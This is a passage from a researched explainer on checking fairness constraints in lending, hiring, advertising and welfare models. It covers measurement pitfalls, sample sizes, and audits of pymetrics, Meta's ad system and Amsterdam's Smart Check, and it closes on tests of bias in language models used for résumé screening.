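If refused applicants are less willing to state their group, the lender's gap can disappear from the data. Suppose everyone in group A states their group. In group B, all 140 approved applicants do, but only 130 of the 260 refused applicants do. The lender would calculate a selection rate of 140/270, or 52%, for group B. Group B would appear to be selected slightly more often than group A, although its real selection rate is 15 points lower.

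A tester can look for this by comparing approval rates between people who stated their group and people who did not. The lender approved 45.7% of applicants overall but none of the 130 people with missing labels.

Companies without any labels can infer them, but mistakes usually make the gap look smaller, as when a tool that put 20% of each group in the wrong one shrank the lender's 15-point gap to about eight. If the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, a tester can correct for them:

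measured gap = real gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of people labelled A who belong to group A, and b is the equivalent share for B. In this example the shares are 0.91 and 0.62, so the measured gap is about 0.52 times the real one, and dividing the measured gap by 0.52 recovers the real gap of 15 points.

The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.52, which nearly doubles it. The tester needs about 3.6 times as many applicants to get back to the original margin. The tester also needs a sample of people who have stated their own group, to estimate a and b.

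Outcome labels can also be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited (2019)* found that the news organisation ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its widely used data set. The two-year reoffending rate appeared to be 45.1%, but fell to 36.2% when corrected. False positive and false negative rates barely changed, so the error would have had little effect on a check of equal opportunity, but would have made any check that relied on the overall reoffending rate wrong.

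### Changes after release

A model can break its constraint without changing if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants, regardless of group. Half of group A's applicants have high incomes, so the model approves 50% of the group. In January, 45% of group B's applicants have high incomes and the model approves 47% of the group, a gap of three points. By September, the lender's advertising has attracted more people with low incomes, and only 25% of group B's applicants have high incomes. The model now approves 35% of group B, and the gap is 15 points.

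In 2021, Ding, Hardt and colleagues used US census data to show that a model that met a fairness criterion in one state could fail it in another. A company that expands into a new region should therefore repeat the outcome check there.

The lender can also undo a constraint by moving the cut-off. Suppose credit scores follow a bell curve with the same average in both groups, but have a standard deviation of 20 points in group A and 30 in group B. With the cut-off at the average, the model approves half of each group. If the lender raises the cut-off by 20 points to reduce its risk, the model will approve 16% of group A and 25% of group B.

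Staff can have a similar effect when they review the model's decisions. A model that approves 48% of group A and 44% of group B meets a five-point tolerance. But if loan officers then approve 10% of the refused applicants in group A and only 2% of those in group B, the final gap is about eight points. A tester who looks only at the model's output would miss the larger gap.

Changing the numerical precision at which a model runs can change whether it meets a fairness constraint. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used the language model Mistral Small 3.2 to predict from census data which people were employed. In a high-precision format, it selected 45% of people, with a gap of 5.7 points between the sexes. In a compressed format that makes models cheaper to run, it selected 54%, with a gap of 4.2 points. With a tolerance of five points, the model fails in the high-precision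 format and passes in the compressed one.

The compressed model was not really fairer, because it failed again when Zhang and Chu adjusted it to select the same number of people as the original. When they changed only the arithmetic and not the stored model, none of the verdicts in their planned, unweighted tests changed. Whenever the format did change a pass or fail at the original cut-offs, the tolerance lay within the result's margin of error. An auditor who reported that margin would have called the result inconclusive in both formats.

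### Subgroups

A constraint on sex and another on age can both hold perfectly while older women do badly. Suppose there are equal numbers of people in each of these four subgroups:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% approved | 70% approved | 50% |
| Women | 70% approved | 30% approved | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate, and younger and older people at the same rate, yet approve older men at more than twice the rate of older women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They proposed applying constraints to a very large number of subgroups at once, with an algorithm that searches for the worst-treated subgroup.

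Checking many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 subgroups that the model treats fairly, using the usual 5% significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter level for each test reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect.

Some subgroups are also too small for a test to show bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness (2025)* calculates what share of a subgroup a model would have to refuse before the difference became statistically significant. In a subgroup of only a few people, even refusing everyone may not be enough. For example, if a lender refuses half of all applicants, there is a 6% chance that it will refuse all four members of a subgroup by luck.

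Testers can get steadier figures for small subgroups by pooling information. A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the subgroup's own rate and the overall rate:

pooled rate = w × subgroup's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w is larger when the subgroup has more members or when rates vary more between subgroups. Suppose the data include 20 qualified older women, of whom the model accepts 60%, while it accepts 80% of qualified people overall. If true rates typically differ between subgroups by about five points, w is 0.24 and the pooled estimate is 75%. The pooled estimate is a better guess on average, but if the model really does accept only 60% of qualified older women, pooling makes a 20-point gap look like a 5-point one. A tester should therefore report the unpooled figure as well.

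### How much data does a check need?

Equal opportunity is particularly demanding to check because only qualified people count. Suppose the test data contain 200 qualified people in one group and 50 in the other, and the model accepts about 80% of each. The standard error of the gap in true positive rates is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.063

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 12 points. Even if the measured gap is exactly zero, the true gap could plausibly be ten points, so these data cannot confirm that the gap is within a five-point tolerance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding 1,000 qualified people to the larger group would reduce the margin only to about 11 points.

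For a margin of five points with equal numbers in each group, the tester needs:

n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 492 qualified people per group

If one group makes up 5% of applicants and 10% of its members qualify, only one applicant in 200 is a qualified member of that group. Finding 492 of them takes about 98,400 applicants. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because a random sample of that size would include thousands of qualified people from the larger group. If 10% of the larger group also qualify, about 259 qualified members of the smaller group are enough for a five-point margin, but finding them still takes about 51,800 applicants.

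A five-point margin of error is also too wide to show that the gap is within a five-point tolerance, unless the measured gap is exactly zero. The whole interval fits inside the tolerance only if the margin is no larger than the distance between the measured gap and the tolerance limit.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for planning such tests. It is designed for outside auditors, who start by assuming that a model is within tolerance and look for evidence that it is not. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal testers might reverse this and require evidence of fairness. The table applies their approach to the same example and shows how many qualified people a tester needs in each group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies within the five-point tolerance.

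| True gap | Qualified people per group | Applicants, if one in 200 is a qualified member of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,345 | 269,000 |
| 2 points | 2,791 | 558,200 |
| 4 points | 25,117 | 5,023,400 |

By comparison, about 300 qualified people per group would give an 80% chance of showing that a true gap of 15 points exceeds the tolerance. Compliance usually takes more data to demonstrate than a serious violation, because a compliant model's gap is never more than five points from the limit, while a serious violation can be far above it. When the sample is small, an auditor will often find no violation for that reason alone.

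Demographic parity is easier to check than equal opportunity because every applicant counts toward the selection rates. For an income prediction model, Singh and colleagues calculated that testing the gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as testing the gap in selection rates. A lender that can't adequately check equal opportunity might check selection rates more precisely, but that would test a different constraint.

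### Algorithms with a built-in safety test

Some training algorithms include an outcome check and do not return a model that fails it. Thomas and colleagues, who presented this approach in *Science* in 2019, call them Seldonian algorithms.

The algorithm divides the data in two. It uses one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to meet the constraint. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on the model's true gap, at a confidence level the developer chooses. If that limit is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

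With a confidence level of 95%, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint. The share of returned models that are unfair can be much higher than 5%. If nearly every model the algorithm tries is unfair, it will usually return nothing, but most of the few models it does return may be unfair ones that passed by luck. A developer who keeps rerunning the algorithm on the same data until it returns a model also loses the guarantee.

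The main drawback of this approach is the amount of data it needs. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved (2017)*, an earlier account of the approach, says that the strictest versions tend to need too much data to be practical, and recommends versions whose guarantee holds only approximately. Even these would face the same difficulty as a human tester. With 492 qualified people per group in the safety test and a tolerance of five points, an algorithm that required the whole 95% interval to fall within that tolerance would almost never return a model, even if every model it tried were perfectly fair.

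A built-in test also detects only some failures. It detects overfitting and, if it uses real decisions, a poor stand-in. It cannot detect wrong group labels, subgroups that nobody specified, or changes after release. A company that used such an algorithm would still need to monitor the model.

### A minimal checking procedure

A tester could cover most of these failures in five steps:

1. **Get the tolerance in writing.** Before anyone sees the results, the developers should record the fairness measure, the groups, the size of the tolerance and the decisions it applies to. They should also explain why the measure suits the system. In the 312 articles that Putman and colleagues reviewed, 75.3% justified their choice of metric only by citing earlier work that had used it.

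2. **Use separate data.** The tester should set aside recent cases, from the population the system will serve, that nobody has used to train or adjust the model. After an implementation check, the tester measures the gap in final decisions, including any made by staff. Free software can do the arithmetic. For example, *Fairlearn (2023)* describes a tool that calculates a performance measure for each group and the differences or ratios between groups.

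3. **Report the margin of error.** The model passes if the whole 95% interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Anything else is inconclusive. The example lender's gap in selection rates is 15 points with a margin of about six, so it clearly fails a five-point tolerance. Its gap in true positive rates is zero, but the margin is nearly eight points, so the result for equal opportunity is inconclusive.

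4. **Check subgroups.** The tester should choose the most important combinations of attributes in advance, report the number of people in each, and say which are too small for a useful result.

5. **Repeat the check after release.** The tester should do this at fixed intervals, and whenever the company changes the model, the cut-off, the software that runs the model or the people it serves. Keeping a record of the numerical format, as Zhang and Chu recommend, makes it easier to tell whether a new result reflects different applicants or a different way of running the same model.

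## What have outside auditors found in systems with fairness measures built in?

Outside auditors have examined built-in fairness measures in a hiring service, Meta's advertising system and a welfare model in Amsterdam. The hiring company, pymetrics, had coded its constraint correctly, but the auditors did not check whether it held for real applicants. Meta met its limits for housing ads, although its method seems to have reduced the number of people who saw the ads. In Amsterdam, a correction that had worked in tests failed on live applications.

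### pymetrics: a correctly coded constraint

pymetrics sells a screening service to employers. An employer asks its best performers in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, to play twelve short games based on psychological studies. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish these employees from a comparison group of past players, and the model then scores job applicants who play the same games. It typically recommends applicants above the 50th percentile and highly recommends those above the 70th.

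The fairness constraint was the four-fifths rule, which required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between men and women and across five racial and ethnic categories at both cut-offs. pymetrics measured this on a "bias group" of past players who had volunteered their sex and race, typically more than 10,000 people. Its software searched for a set of game results that predicted performance well with little difference between groups. If no model passed, pymetrics did not deploy one.

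*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how four researchers from Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. pymetrics gave them its source code, internal documents and eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build a model step by step. One notebook was a blank template. The other seven came from completed client projects, but only one of these included the data. The auditors kept their planned tests secret from the company. After their analysis, they watched a data scientist build and deploy a model and confirmed that the code they had been given matched what the company used.

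The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They then tried to trick the software with manipulated data about a client's employees, but could not produce a biased model that passed the test. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and releasing an unchecked model. To prevent this, pymetrics required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist to review the work. The auditors considered this reasonable protection. Both data scientists were developers, so pymetrics's routine evaluation of the constraint did not depend on testers.

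The auditors also checked whether the software's handling of missing data could have distorted the fairness test. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median result for all players, and some groups had more gaps than others. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and measured the impact ratio again. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

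This is strong evidence that pymetrics had implemented its constraint properly, but weaker evidence about outcomes. The auditors recalculated the impact ratio for only one client's model. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects in 2020, and it chose five of the notebooks at random. Even if all five followed the standard process, up to 45% of its other projects could have departed from it (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

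From Wilson and colleagues' description, it seems that the software used the bias group to search for a fair set of game results, and pymetrics then used the same group to test the final model. That makes the test less independent than one on new data. The result also has a margin of error. For example, if the bias group contained 2,000 people from each racial or ethnic category and 30% of the most successful category passed, a measured impact ratio of exactly 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.89.

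Real applicants may also differ from the people in the bias group. The auditors could not determine whether they did, but were somewhat reassured by a company study in which people in different groups were similarly willing to state their sex and race. pymetrics said it repeated the fairness test on real applicants after release and replaced any model that failed. Those later tests would be the best evidence on whether the constraint held, but the auditors did not examine them.

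### Can a company pay for an independent audit?

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are co-authors of the paper. The auditors took several precautions. The company paid the university through a grant before it saw the findings, so it could not make payment depend on a good result. The auditors could publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and they made the contract and budget public. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to carry them out.

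Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them. It concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability, and proposes standards that regulators would enforce.

The agreed scope probably mattered more than the money. The researchers agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the decision to test for bias only after training. They also agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women. Suppose women pass at 0.85 times the men's rate, Black applicants pass at 0.85 times the White applicants' rate, and the two effects multiply. The model would meet the four-fifths rule for both sex and race, but Black women would pass at only 0.72 times the rate of White men.

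According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations but was concerned that regulators did not recognise such a standard, so a company that chose a less accurate model to meet it could face a legal dispute. This legal risk is a real constraint on the company, but as a result the auditors' verdict covers only the definition of fairness that pymetrics had chosen.

The agreement also limited what the public could see. In the separate audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues blacked out a section on how the company trains its models because the company asked them to. The joint paper gives a less detailed account of the training.

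pymetrics had no reason to dispute a result in its favour. In a later white paper, pymetrics (2023) still told customers that it "proactively" removed bias from each of its algorithms. The audit supports this claim only for the standard hiring product as it stood in summer 2020.

### Meta: limits on who sees housing ads

In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of discriminating in how it showed housing ads to Facebook users. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled the case that month, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

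VRS compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions (the number of times Meta shows the ad):

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Meta weights each group's share of the eligible audience by how many ads of any kind its members saw in the previous 30 days. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. When VRS measures a difference, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

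The settlement did not require every ad to meet the limit. It set a tolerance for each ad and a target for the share of ads within that tolerance. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job and pays it, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for May to August 2024:

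| Tolerance for each ad | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to one decimal place, as expected, since it applied the same formula to totals Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculation process on artificial data. It found, for example, that the results depend on how confident Meta must be about a person's race before assigning them to a group, but concluded that none of the problems it noticed were large enough to change the verdict. Guidehouse could detect mistakes in the calculation this way, but could not independently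 confirm who had seen the ads.

### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) without the company's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. They inferred from public statements that the label switches VRS on. The ads were for things such as hair products, golf, university courses and insurance rather than housing, because Meta can reject unlabelled housing ads.

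The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. They tested six ads on three audiences, separately for sex and race, which made 36 pairs. Meta does not tell advertisers their viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location.

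The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS, so the system had less to correct.

These results partly depend on assuming that VRS works. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the averaging does not explain why ads for such different products reached similar audiences with VRS and much less balanced ones without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that VRS makes delivery more even, but weaker evidence of how close delivery comes to Meta's target.

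Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system beyond housing, and Meta later applied it voluntarily to employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product ad on three audiences. The table gives the approximate results, and its last column shows how far each is from their estimate that Black users made up 42% of the eligible audience.

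| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |

VRS seems to have had much less effect on ads with the employment and credit labels. This result comes from only one ad, so the size of the difference could be unusual. It also does not show that Meta broke a limit, because the settlement's targets apply only to housing and Meta has not published targets for the other categories.

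### What Meta's limits leave out

An ad can meet Meta's limit without reaching more people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Each sex gets half of the impressions. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad.

In their experiments, each ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average with VRS than without it, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The hair product ad normally reached more women than men and more Black users than White users. In four of its six tests, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups being compared. This is called levelling down, because it narrows the gap without helping the group that was worse off. Some of the extra cost could have other causes, because the two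 versions of each ad ran on different audiences, where they may have faced different competition, and the housing label may do more than switch on VRS.

More even delivery did not require lower reach. The researchers instead split the $20 equally among four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with VRS. Most advertisers lack the data to do this, but Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them using its own estimates.

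They also point out that the settlement counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Using 2024 data on political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, they calculated that if the 19% of ads allowed to exceed the 10% tolerance for race were the ones with the most impressions, those ads would account for 79% of all impressions.

There is no evidence that Meta exploits this loophole. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the wider group that included smaller ads. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small, so ads with millions could have done poorly without it showing in these figures.

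Meta said in July 2023 that the independent reviewer had verified its compliance, which was true for the agreed targets. That statement came two years before the external evaluation, so it does not address the criticisms about cost, reach or employment ads. The Justice Department announced that the court would oversee the agreement until June 27, 2026.

An earlier change to Meta's advertising tools had also failed to remove bias. Imana and colleagues cite an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues of Special Ad Audiences, a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The audit found that demographic bias persisted despite measures Meta had accepted in a 2019 settlement with a fair housing group. Meta stopped offering the tool for housing ads as part of the 2022 settlement.

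### Amsterdam: a correction that stopped working

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalism organisation analysed the model, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center also published their joint article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

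Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 details, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details that could stand in for them.

An unnecessary investigation can be stressful and delay payments, so the city wanted to spread this burden evenly. It compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

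| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. But the last row shows that the model's flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones.

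The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among those who had not needed investigating. The reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in the last row of the table and made the model less fair to full-time parents on another measure of false positives.

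The proofs rule out perfect equality on all of these measures at once when groups have different base rates, but an imperfect model can sometimes improve on several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed. The trade-off was easy to foresee in Amsterdam, because the model was already wrong less often when it flagged non-Dutch applicants. Reducing the number of mistakes about them tended to widen that difference.

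The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding those that needed investigating.

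Some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. The gap would be 2.7 percentage points, which is within the 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. If both shares were twice as high, the gap would be statistically significant. Either way, the city could not show that the fairness it had measured before the pilot still held.

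The causes are uncertain. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so Lighthouse Reports thinks the model's cut-off was too low. That would explain the extra investigations better than the change in the direction of the bias. The new pattern resembled that of the human caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. The investigators may have judged some groups' applications differently, and the city admitted that deciding whether an application needed investigating was partly subjective.

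### How the city responded

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such a large bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

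The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city replied after publication that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected to the city's decision because it meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. A fair comparison would have measured the model and the caseworkers on the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not do this for the pilot because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

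In the Algorithm Register, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim comes from tests run before the pilot. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it abandoned the model, and did not add the pilot's results.

### What could each auditor see?

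| Auditor | Access to the system | Data on results | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University (pymetrics) | Source code, documents and a live demonstration | Individual records for one client's model | Real applicants after release |
| Guidehouse (Meta) | Meta's calculation process, tested on artificial data | Totals for each ad, supplied by Meta | Whether those totals were right |
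| Imana and colleagues (Meta) | None beyond what any advertiser has | Their own test ads | Meta's baseline and its code |
| Lighthouse Reports (Amsterdam) | Code, documents and several versions of the model | Totals that the city calculated for them | Individual applications |

None of these auditors had both the code and results data independent of the developer. The Northeastern team could inspect every step of the fairness test but had to trust pymetrics' records. Imana and colleagues did not have to trust Meta's figures, but they could not tell why VRS had so little effect on employment ads. With access to the code, they might have learned whether Meta had set a looser tolerance for those ads or made a mistake.

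Lighthouse Reports came closest to a full view of a system over time, because it had results from before and after the correction and from the pilot. European data protection law prevented it from seeing individual records, so it designed tests and the city ran them. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, including its split of the data for training and testing. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but could not rule it out.

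Auditors could combine these methods. Imana and colleagues suggest that a reviewer such as Guidehouse should run test ads as well as check Meta's totals. An auditor of a hiring system could likewise inspect the code and ask employers directly for the results of real applications. This would cost more, but the developer would no longer be the only source of evidence.

### Constraints that are too narrow and constraints that stop holding

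Meta met the fairness constraint on its housing ads, but the constraint was too narrow for its purpose. Guidehouse could repeat its check every four months and never find the problem with reach, because the formula does not count how many different people see an ad. Imana and colleagues recommend changing the requirement to measure variance by the number of people reached, and adding a rule that VRS must not reduce an ad's total impressions.

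Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes a broader version of this criticism in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She argues that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, many of which may not serve the purpose of seeking equality. For example, a company could equalise selection rates by choosing some women at random, which would do little for the most qualified women.

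Amsterdam had the opposite problem. The city chose its measure after considering the harm of unnecessary investigations, but equality on that measure did not last. Its reweighting was technically bias mitigation rather than a fairness constraint, but a constraint could have failed in the same way because it would also have relied on past data. The city discovered the failure because it measured the results again during the pilot.

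The fairness constraint examined in the pymetrics audit did not cover combinations of groups or the employer's final hiring decisions. The auditors also did not check whether the constraint still held after release.

### How far do these cases generalise?

These cases are not a random sample of systems with fairness measures. pymetrics volunteered for its audit and used fairness to sell its product. Amsterdam handed over its documents immediately, whereas Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year trying to get similar material in other investigations. The journalists concluded that the city was so open because it had worked hard to make the model fair. Organisations that expect to do badly have less reason to cooperate, so a good result from a volunteer is weak evidence about other systems.

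Amsterdam tested for bias, consulted experts and ran a pilot, and its correction still failed, so less careful organisations may have similar failures without knowing it. Rotterdam's city government told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias. However, journalists and researchers tend to choose systems they suspect of having problems, so published audits could make failure look more common than it is.

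There are also very few cases. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, few systems built on principles of responsible AI have faced independent scrutiny by journalists. Wilson and colleagues thought theirs might be the first published fairness audit in which a private company willingly cooperated with outside investigators. Most of the earlier audits they cite tested systems from the outside, where auditors usually cannot tell whether the developer set a fairness constraint. Counting the gaps auditors have found would therefore not show how often fairness constraints fail.

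A regulator could get a better estimate by choosing systems at random from a public list, then asking each developer for its tolerance, its code and its latest results. For government systems, the regulator could start with the Dutch Algorithm Register, but it would need to measure the results itself because entries can be outdated, like the one for Smart Check.

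## What changes when a team uses a model trained by someone else?

pymetrics, Meta and Amsterdam's city government could all change the systems they were trying to make fair. Many teams cannot. They send text to another company's general-purpose model through an interface and get text back, as 42.5% of respondents in Baldwin and colleagues' survey do.

A fairness constraint limits which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) a model can end up with. A team that uses a model through an interface usually can't see its weights or change how the maker trains it. The maker can, but it trains the model for thousands of uses and doesn't know which gap a particular lender wants to limit, or how large a gap the lender will accept. If a team has the data, hardware and skills, it can instead download a model whose weights are public and train it further under a constraint.

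### What can take the place of a constraint?

The easiest substitute for a fairness constraint is an instruction in the prompt, the text that the team sends to the model. An employer might tell the model to ignore race and sex. The team can also put examples of past decisions in the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests eight ways of doing this, some of which control how many examples come from the disadvantaged group and how many have a favourable result. Neither instructions nor examples set a limit on the gap between groups.

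A team can also filter the model's input, for example by deleting names and pronouns from résumés. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and still found bias linked to subtle social and cultural cues. An output filter can block offensive text, but it cannot detect a gap in approval rates if it checks one answer at a time.

Adjusting the decision threshold comes closest to a real constraint, because the team can choose cut-offs that meet a stated tolerance. The team needs the model's scores to do this, and coarse scores make it difficult. Suppose a model rates applicants from 1 to 5 and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 4, which is 50% of group A and 35% of group B. If another 30% of group B scored 3, lowering that group's cut-off to 3 would raise its selection rate to 65%, creating a 15-point gap in the other direction. To equalise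 the rates, the employer would have to interview a random half of the group B applicants who scored 3. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Some makers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer usually chooses the examples but not the formula that training minimises, and so can't add a limit on the gap between groups. Fine-tuning on balanced examples is therefore bias mitigation, much like reweighting.

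A team that uses any of these substitutes can still write down a tolerance and check the model's decisions against it.

### How can a tester measure a gap in free text?

If the model answers yes or no, a tester can compare selection rates as usual. With free text, the tester first has to turn the answers into something countable, and the result can depend on how they do this.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same. For each version, five mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

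The average salary estimate was higher for men in every test, by 1% to 2.8%. The job lists for men and women contained similar numbers of management roles. The recommendations for women used more words about warmth and fewer words about agency, such as "decisive". A tester who looked only at the job lists would therefore have seen much less bias than one who looked at salaries.

Part of the difference came from the résumés. The researchers had described women with words such as "empathetic" and men with words such as "decisive", and the recommendations largely repeated these descriptions. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

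A team can also have a second model grade the text. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether models treat opposing political views equally well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded the answers to 250 prompts, its results differed most from the Claude graders' results on answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed although one did not engage with the request. A tester who uses a grading model should therefore compare some of its grades with human grades.

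Most tests of language models, including the one by Keita and colleagues, compare versions of the same document. These paired tests do not measure the gap between real groups of applicants, and neither does changing only the group on a loan application.

### Do anti-bias instructions work?

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a paired test to examine instructions in the prompt. They took up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate.

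Every prompt included one of four instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. The third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity.

The simple version of the test contained little else. The realistic version added the employer's name (Meta), the job's possible locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table averages the published results over the four instructions and shows how many percentage points more often the models chose Black candidates than White ones. A minus sign means the model favoured White candidates.

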